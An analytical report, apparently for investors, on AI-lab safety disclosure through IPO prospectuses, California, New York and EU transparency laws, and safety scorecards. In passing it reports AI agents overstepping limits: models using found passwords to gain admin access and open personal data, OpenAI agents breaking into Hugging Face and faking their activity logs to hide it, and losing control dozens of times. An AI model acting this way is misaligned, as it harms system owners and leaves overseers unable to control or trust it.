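The prospectus partly shows what the lab released despite known risks. If Anthropic's most capable models can help weapon makers and the company calls its safeguards "incomplete", it is probably selling some models with dangerous abilities behind protections it knows are imperfect. That may be a reasonable decision, but an investor would have to look elsewhere to learn who made it and on what evidence.

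Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. This is the most specific safety passage that the close readings describe, and the events had already been public for weeks or months.

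Anthropic wrote that concerns had been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It gave no names or numbers in that sentence and did not say whether its management agreed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan.

Before the filing came out, The State of AI described a dilemma for Anthropic. If the company used the same terms as its own staff, it would give plaintiffs' lawyers a signed concession that its main product might be catastrophically dangerous. If it used milder terms, its alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, would be on record contradicting it. In the filing, Anthropic reported the concern without endorsing it, which partly avoids both problems.

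Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the lab with access like an employee's. The accountants who sign the financial statements have no duty to check the prospectus's safety claims.

Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic also courts business customers by stressing how careful it is. But the company warns that models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, because its success depends on having the best models. Even if safety attracts customers, the pressure to release models could still outweigh it. An investor would need to know how many customers chose Anthropic for its safety, and how many left when a release was late.

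### What the prospectus leaves out

Investors can compare Anthropic's profit margin with another company's because accounting rules define what counts as revenue and cost. No such rules exist for safety, and the prospectus has no safety metrics that investors could compare across labs. Useful metrics would include the share of expert attacks that got past a model's safeguards, the hours of testing before each release, and the time between an incident and its discovery. A lab could publish all of these without revealing its methods.

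Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but largely omits the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. The prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of professional skills. Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, proposes that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering harm to third parties.

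This gap follows from the purpose of a prospectus. In the worked example, an accident cost investors $500 billion and outsiders $5,000 billion. A prospectus has to cover the $5,000 billion only to the extent that it might cost shareholders money through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. Anthropic does warn that a catastrophe could be too large to insure, and that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover one. That warning matters to shareholders because an uninsured loss would fall on the company first.

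### xAI inside SpaceX, and OpenAI's sealed draft

SpaceX's risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Ortutay, or about 15% of its prospectus, compared with 28% of Anthropic's. Those pages covered rockets, satellites and a social network as well as xAI. Even if half of them had been about AI, that would be 19 pages, a fifth of the length of Anthropic's risk factors.

SpaceX's lawyers had less legal reason to describe a risk that is small compared with the rest of the group, so the page count doesn't show that xAI is less careful or less honest. Buyers of SpaceX shares still know less about the lab they are investing in.

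Augment noted that SpaceX's filing revealed a reported contract for computing power, worth $1.25 billion a month, between xAI and a competitor, Anthropic, whose own draft was still secret. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, none of them written by the company. Investors in a private lab can search the filings of the lab's partners, customers and suppliers. They will mostly find contracts and investments, because a partner has little reason to report how the lab tests its models.

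OpenAI's draft prospectus is still confidential, and the notice a company publishes when it submits a draft is no substitute. When Anthropic (2026) announced its own draft in June, it said that it might sell shares and had not set the number or price, but it did not mention its models.

Ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to scrutinise OpenAI's documents. The request could give investors more information, but it probably won't make OpenAI's models safer. SEC staff check whether a company has disclosed what the law requires, and can keep asking questions until they are satisfied. They do not judge whether the shares are a good investment or the product is safe. The attorneys general could ask SEC staff to press OpenAI on whether it describes the Hugging Face break-in as something that happened or only as something that could happen.

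The SEC normally publishes its letters to a company, and the company's replies, at least 20 business days after it clears an offering. Anthropic's could therefore appear from about mid-December 2026. The letters will show whether the SEC asked about safety, and OpenAI's investors could use them to guess which questions OpenAI will have to answer.

States are also investigating OpenAI directly. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported that several states subpoenaed the company over the safety of its chatbot's users within days of its June filing. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that 42 attorneys general were involved and that they were also looking at data practices and child protection. If OpenAI lists while the investigation is open, and the investigation is material, its prospectus will have to describe it,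 which would give investors a dated account of what the states are asking.

When OpenAI files publicly, it will also have to publish its June draft. The draft dates from before the July break-in but after staff found agents reaching the internet in late May. The wording of its warnings could show whether its drafters knew about that discovery.

### Whether the warnings are worth reading

Critics complain first that a risk factor doesn't commit the company to act. Anthropic can warn that its models may advance faster than its safety measures and then let that happen, and the warning would help its defence if shareholders sued. Mowshowitz thought the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and noted that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Some investors wanted action before more disclosure. According to Law360's *NYC Comptroller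 Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who helps oversee the city's pension funds, urged Anthropic to pause the listing until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development. Anthropic went ahead with the listing.

The other complaint is that nobody can find the important parts among 69,800 words. Mowshowitz called most of the text in such documents repetitive boilerplate, but added that "the parts that count still count". Since 2020 the SEC has required companies with more than 15 pages of risk factors to add a summary of no more than two pages, which in Anthropic's case would have to cover more than 90 pages.

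Defenders of the prospectus point to the law. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that one of the great things about US markets was that companies must set out their risks "in a very clear way". Shareholders can also sue over a lab's blog post under Rule 10b-5, but they must prove intent or recklessness. With a prospectus they only have to prove the error, and the directors and banks share the liability, so more people check each sentence.

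Specific factual claims in a prospectus are better evidence of a lab's safety practice than risk warnings or opinions. Companies can be punished for leaving out a risk but hardly ever for including too many, so their lawyers add warnings freely. If every lab warns of catastrophe, the warning can't help an investor choose between them. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere opinion in a prospectus is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company omits facts that undercut it. A lab therefore takes much less legal risk by writing "We believe our safeguards are effective" than by writing "our safeguards stopped 97 of 100 attacks".

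Liability gives investors the most reason to trust statements about past events. If Anthropic's statement that four of its models reached real systems were false, for example, a shareholder could prove that and collect damages. An investor short of time should start with the passages in the risk factors that are written in the past tense.

### The training delay as a disclosure

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The essay, published on his personal website, mostly set out proposals for AI legislation. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the delay was mainly to give the company time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei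 said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if it needed to. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quoted the company's aim of holding itself "to a higher standard of safety".

Investors may already have known part of this. On the day trading began, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that the prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model, to guard against the theft of weights. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that its safety measures could slow it relative to competitors and affect its revenue. The delay is probably the one described in the essay, though neither account confirms it. If it is, a careful reader of the prospectus knew the main fact before the essay appeared,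 and the essay added the minimum length, the work on alignment and the possibility of a further wait.

The prospectus is the stronger source for that fact, because a false statement there could make Anthropic liable under Section 11. The essay is easier to read and gives fuller reasons. The six-week delay was modest, but Anthropic took it alone, which doesn't fit well with Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, in which the company seemed unwilling to slow down unless the whole industry did.

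*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and that the shares rose on the news. Both points suggest that investors cared about the delay, so it may have been material. But the SEC's list of events for current reports does not include changes to a training schedule, so Anthropic could choose where to announce it.

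Amodei's personal website is an unusual place for a listed company's news. In 2013 the SEC examined a Facebook post by Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, and concluded that companies may announce material news on social media if they have told investors which accounts to follow. Investors can check whether Anthropic lists Amodei's site among its official channels. Using the site made little difference this time, because news organisations reported the delay the same day. It could matter if he mentioned a failed test in a long essay that news organisations did not cover.

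As of 5 December, no current report from Anthropic on a safety matter was publicly known. That is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, since the company had been listed for only 16 days and most safety events would not require such a report. The next fixed deadline is the end of March 2027, when its first annual report is due. In that report, Anthropic will have to update its risk factors and describe how it manages cybersecurity risks and how its board oversees them. This description should cover the protection of model weights. Section 11 will not normally apply to the annual report, so shareholders who sue over a false statement in it will generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

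## What transparency laws give an investor

A prospectus covers safety only as far as it affects shareholders, and a private lab doesn't have to publish one. Several newer laws address harm to the public and apply to both private and listed labs. As of December 2026, the most important for investors were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's.

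Under these laws, labs publish some documents and send others to a government office in confidence. Investors can read the published documents, but not the incident reports or most details about unreleased models.

### What each law requires

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because xAI is part of SpaceX, it counts as a large developer regardless of its own revenue.

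California law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the lab's approach to ten matters, including how it sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its own models internally. If the lab materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The lab can meet this last requirement by including the information in a system card.

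California's Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential documents. Large developers send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Labs must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

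New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and labs must comply from January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as closely tracking California's SB 53 in many respects. One difference is that labs must report incidents within 72 hours. Another, according to Pozza and colleagues, is that a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, can write detailed rules. The office may have the power to specify what a summary of test results has to contain, which SB 53 leaves to the labs.

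Among developers of general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Developers must test these models, secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes these duties in more detail for labs that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

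Labs that follow the code send their full safety framework and a full report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. They publish shortened versions only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. European officials may therefore have a fuller account of a lab's safety practice than any US regulator, while the public is entitled to less information than under SB 53.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
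|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Similar to California | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations on the EU market |
| Published | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Similar to California | Summary of training data; shortened safety documents in some cases |
| Only for the authority | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports | Full framework, model reports and incident reports |
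| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

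New York delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In the EU, labs have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

Congress could override the state laws, including SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts it. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced that July, aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

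Neither became law. By December, none of the three main bills in Congress would have overridden stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable political shift. Investors can therefore rely on SB 53 for now and expect New York's law to take effect on schedule. Both states may accept federal incident rules in place of their own, so a future federal law could change where labs send incident reports.

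### What an investor can obtain

The table sets the duties against the six questions an investor needs answered.

| Question | What labs or states publish | What only officials see | Can an investor obtain the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the lab test? | A summary of its risk assessments for each new model | Full model reports in the EU; summaries on internal use in California | Partly, for the dangers the lab chose to assess |
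| What failed? | A summary of results | Fuller results in the EU | Partly, and in the lab's own words |
| What did the lab release anyway? | The release date, the framework's rules and the steps the lab took to follow them | The EU model report's case for release | Sometimes, by comparing the results with the framework |
| What went wrong in use? | Anonymised state totals from 2027 | Incident reports | No |
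| Who objected? | Anonymised totals of protected staff reports from 2027 | The staff reports themselves | No |
| Who outside has checked? | The extent of outside evaluators' involvement | More about their work in the EU | Partly, but not necessarily what they found |

An investor may still be able to get some of the confidential documents from the lab. SB 53 limits what state officials may do with a lab's filings, but it doesn't stop the lab from giving copies to others. An investor negotiating with a private lab could ask for copies of everything it sends to California, New York and the AI Office about its models' risks. Under the model venture contract, a company can refuse to write a new document for an investor, but these documents already exist. The lab could still refuse by citing confidentiality, so the investor would need a clause that lists the documents by name.

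SB 53 might also help investors because it bans large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, their management of that risk or their compliance with their frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were both honest and reasonable. It isn't limited to published documents, so it seems to cover a written answer to an investor's question.

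A lab can break this rule by carelessly making a false statement, whereas a shareholder suing under Rule 10b-5 must prove intent or recklessness. Only the attorney general can sue under this law, so an investor could report a false answer but could not use the law to collect damages.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold

On 10 August 2026 an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the July break-in by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

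The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois define the term identically, and that three of its four categories require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The other harm-based category is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage.

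SB 53 also doesn't count a fall in share value as property damage. In the earlier worked example, an accident cost investors $500 billion. If most of that was lost share value and nobody was hurt, the accident might not count as a critical safety incident.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet. They also noted in July that public reporting did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

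In late August, after the official had spoken, METR's investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI. But a spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach connected with an AI lab.

The EU code is broader and gives labs five days to report a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights, even if nobody is hurt. Investors would not see that report either. If someone steals a model's weights, shareholders in a listed lab are more likely to find out through the SEC's rule on material cybersecurity incidents than through any of the AI laws.

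Even when an incident qualifies in California, the lab has to report only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The state's annual summaries, which start on 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymised and combined information, so investors won't be able to tell from them which labs had incidents. If the first summary records no incidents, that will mean the state had reviewed no incident reports from labs.

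### One framework and one model report

An investor can rely on a published document to the extent that it is specific, comparable across labs, timely, verified by someone outside the lab and tied to a penalty large enough to matter. OpenAI's safety framework and its system card for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex are a useful test of these criteria because they led to the first public accusation that a lab had broken SB 53.

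OpenAI released the model in February 2026 and treated it as reaching its "high" danger level for cybersecurity. Within about a week, a watchdog group called the Midas Project had compared the release with the framework and alleged that OpenAI had left out required safeguards against the model acting against its developers' wishes. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said those safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (Nolan, 2026). A spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

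The documents had enough detail for an outsider to spot a possible breach, but not to determine whether one had occurred. That is still an improvement for investors, because before 2026 a lab's framework was a public promise that no law required it to keep.

The documents are much less useful for comparing labs. OpenAI's "high" level comes from its own scale, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind use different scales. Each lab also chooses its own tests and how to score them. An investor who reads three system cards therefore can't conclude that the model with the lowest danger rating is the safest.

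Investors get timely information about models that a lab sells, because the report must appear no later than the release, but not about models that the lab only uses internally. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Midas Project's founder said that, on a plain reading of OpenAI's framework, the models involved were at "critical", the highest level. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2026) asked about this. One of those models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so SB 53 did not require a public report on it. OpenAI might have described the prototype's risks in a confidential summary to the state, which investors can't read.

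Neither document needs outside verification. SB 53 requires a lab to describe how it uses third parties to assess its models, but not to use any particular one or publish that party's conclusions. A lab that made very little use of third parties can comply by summarising that limited use.

The penalties are small. In the worked example, being careful cost a lab $15 billion. California can fine a lab at most $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove at least 15,000 violations for the fines to match that amount. The EU could fine a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue $600 million, which is still only 4% of the $15 billion. A proven violation might hurt the lab more by driving away customers or helping shareholders win a fraud case. Investors who want a larger penalty can ask for a warranty that the lab has followed its published framework, with damages if it has not.

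### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no lab was publicly known to have been fined under SB 53 or the EU Act. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

California has pursued OpenAI mainly by means other than SB 53. In August the attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of September he served a subpoena (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). In November the state sued. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. However, California's unfair competition law allows suits over conduct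 that breaks other laws, so the state could still rely on SB 53 in the case.

The complaint has already given investors information that SB 53 did not. It states that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Investors could not have learned that number from OpenAI's framework or system cards. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. These are one side's claims, which no court has tested yet. If the case goes ahead, investors could learn far more from the evidence than from the state's anonymised summaries.

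### Whether compliance says anything about quality

Supporters of SB 53 see it as an improvement on voluntary disclosure. The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. Now every large lab has to address the same ten topics, so investors can notice when a lab says very little about one of them, such as the internal use of its models. A lab also risks a penalty if it lies or ignores its own rules.

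*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to let labs write their own frameworks. AI changes so fast that detailed rules could soon be out of date, and the labs have much of the expertise needed to write good ones. SB 53 therefore leaves labs to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check it. The state can then use what it learns to write stricter laws. But the paper also says that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

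Critics think the labs have too much freedom. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told the US Senate that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". In its letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

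SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, dropped that requirement from SB 53 to get a law passed. He told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but its leaders have since called for strengthening SB 53.

California's government has moved towards the critics. On 18 November it recommended that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards, and that labs undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). It also wants labs to report more kinds of incidents. The proposals need legislation, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act on them quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom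 America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The critics are right on the narrower question of what an investor can learn from compliance. Suppose one lab promises 200 hours of expert attacks on each model before release and manages only 150. Another promises "appropriate testing" and does ten hours. The first lab has broken its framework and could owe a fine, while the second has probably complied, though it tested far less. A law that punishes broken promises without setting a minimum for them gives labs a reason to promise less. Arnold and Llerena describe a related problem: if a risk assessment triggers a duty to report but the law sets no minimum for the assessment, a lab can gain by assessing less.

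An investor should therefore judge how demanding a framework is before asking whether the lab has followed it. The 30-day rule helps because it creates a dated public record of every material change and the lab's reasons for it. If a lab replaces a number with a qualitative description shortly before a major release, investors can ask the lab to explain the change.

### What the bills in Congress would add

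Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up government evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. For investors, the main difference from SB 53 is that someone other than the lab would judge the results.

Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a lab would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Approval would give investors some assurance that the government had examined the model, but it wouldn't help them choose between labs, since every covered model on sale would have it. A refusal would be more informative. A publicly traded lab would find it hard to hide one if investors were expecting revenue from the model, but a private lab might be able to conceal it unless the regulator published its decisions.

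The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the labs. They could see failed tests, incidents and perhaps staff objections, which are the hardest things for investors to find out about. Investors would benefit directly only if the evaluators published what they found. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Labs would then have to pay for some of the harm to outsiders, which would give shareholders a larger financial reason to ask about safety.

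Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July required the largest developers to publish model reports, undergo independent audits, report incidents and assess risks on an ongoing basis. If those duties survive and the audit results are public, the bill could still be the most useful of the three to investors, because they could compare labs using evidence that the labs did not write themselves.

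The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, at least a year after OpenAI's expected listing.

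## Using external safety scorecards

Investors can consult scorecards from several non-profits and universities without waiting for Congress. These grade AI labs on safety practice or openness, mostly from public evidence. They are free and easy to read, but they measure different things, and the graders can't inspect a lab's own records.

### How the graders work

The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* came out in July 2026. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from system cards, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey of the companies. They grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance.

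Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The indicators have no fixed weights, so each expert decides which matter most. The institute averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain grades. It cannot check the companies' claims and assumes that their official reports are true.

SaferAI, a research non-profit, scores only the text of safety frameworks. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist, a weight and a score from 0% to 100%. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the lab "may consider" something. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the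 whole process.

Stanford University's index measures openness, which is only partly about safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items, with one point for each item a company had adequately disclosed. Thirty-four of the items concern the data, computing power and other resources that went into the model. Two people scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time.

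| Lab | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (top grade 4.3) | Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | Wan and colleagues, December 2025 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20% | 41 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% | 31 |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | No score | No score |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | No score | 26 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 16% | 14 |
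| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No score | 32 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | No score | 18 |

Some of the Stanford totals come from Aigazine, a news site, and Mistral's 18 is calculated from the published average of 40.69. IBM scored highest in that index, with 95. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI has since updated its online ratings, most recently in July 2026, so the percentages in the table may differ from the current ones.

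Small differences between letter grades mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the institute reports the company's grade as a C+ in one place and a C in another. If five experts graded a domain, the gap would have closed if two of them had marked OpenAI one step higher.

Investors can also buy environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings from agencies such as MSCI and Sustainalytics, which mostly rate listed companies. But a rating of Alphabet covers its data centres, labour practices and board, so an investor learns very little from it about how Google DeepMind tests a model.

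### What went into Meta's D+

Meta received a D+ for governance and accountability, a domain with four indicators. One covers a company's structure and whether anything enforceable puts safety ahead of profit. The other three cover how much of its whistleblowing policy a company has made public, how good the policy is on paper, and whether staff can safely raise concerns in practice.

A company can score well on the first two whistleblowing indicators by writing and publishing a good policy, but only the last one requires evidence that the policy works. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's policy was reasonably good, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

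Because the panel doesn't use fixed weights, nobody outside it can tell how many points Meta lost for its conduct. An investor can still enter policy and practice in separate columns, with "reasonable" and "poor" for Meta. A lab with a thin policy and a good record might get the same D+ as Meta, and most investors should prefer that lab.

The same exercise is useful for the information-sharing domain, where Anthropic got a B+ and xAI a D. Five of its ten indicators record whether a company has signed, filed or answered something, such as the institute's own survey. The risk assessment domain is more demanding because the panel looks for tests that a lab has run. The reviewers found that no company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model they were grading, and that almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests.

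eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use. To learn that, an investor needs results from tests in which someone attacks the model. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, attacked four leading models and, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), ranked them by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A lab can't improve its result by rewriting a policy, but the test covers only one kind of failure.

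### When a lab declines to answer

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's latest survey, but xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The institute filled in what it could about those four from public sources, so they didn't fail automatically. A lab that declines scores lower on the one indicator for answering the survey, and on any others where its answer would have been the only evidence.

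The experts disagreed on how to treat the gaps. When they graded governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. The institute concedes that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

xAI had answered earlier surveys, and it fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition it skipped. The reviewers had other reasons to mark it down, including reports that people had used its chatbot to make sexualized images of minors, so its silence probably explains only part of the fall.

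If a company declines to submit a report, the Stanford team may score it anyway or leave it out of its transparency index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% in 2024. The team wrote its own reports on six of the others, including Anthropic and xAI, and left out ten, including Microsoft and Nvidia.

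The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Some of that gap reflects the effort companies put into the scoring process. All 13 could reply to their draft scores, and those that did gained almost ten points on average, more than the six-point gap between Google and OpenAI. Anthropic outscored both without writing a report.

SaferAI does not send companies a questionnaire, and it does not score companies that have no framework. Mistral promised in 2024 to publish a framework but had not done so by the time of the study. SaferAI therefore left Mistral out of its ranking, though an investor might reasonably have put it last.

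### Comparing the rankings

Eight labs appear in both the Future of Life Institute's index and Stanford's. The table ranks them among themselves.

| Lab | Rank: Future of Life Institute | Rank: Wan and colleagues | Difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| xAI | 6 | 8 | 4 |
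| DeepSeek | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Mistral | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The formula is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each lab's two ranks and n is the number of labs. Here S is 18 and n is 8, so the correlation is 1 − 108/504, or 0.79.

Much of the graders' apparently strong agreement comes from both placing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above everyone else. Among the other five labs, the correlation is only 0.2. An investor choosing between OpenAI and Google DeepMind would get opposite answers from the two graders.

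DeepSeek accounts for half of S, and without it the correlation would be 0.93. DeepSeek publishes its model's weights and describes how it built the model, so it earned 75% of Stanford's points for information about the model, while OpenAI and Google earned none. But it got only 20% of the points for disclosing risks and none for monitoring after release. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave it an F for risk assessment. DeepSeek's fourth place is close to irrelevant for an investor worried about accidents.

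SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both scored five of the labs, and their rankings of those labs have a correlation of 0.9. The rankings differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta, which SaferAI scored one percentage point apart. SaferAI and Stanford have six companies in common, including Amazon, and their rankings have a correlation of 0.54. With six companies, two random rankings would agree at least that well about 15% of the time.

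### Why ratings disagree

ESG ratings have the same problem, and researchers can study it across far more companies. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. By comparison, credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's have a correlation of 0.92.

They traced the disagreement to three causes. Agencies may cover different topics (scope), assess the same topic with different indicators (measurement), or weigh the topics differently (weights). Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%. They also found that an agency with a good opinion of a company overall tended to give it better marks on individual topics.

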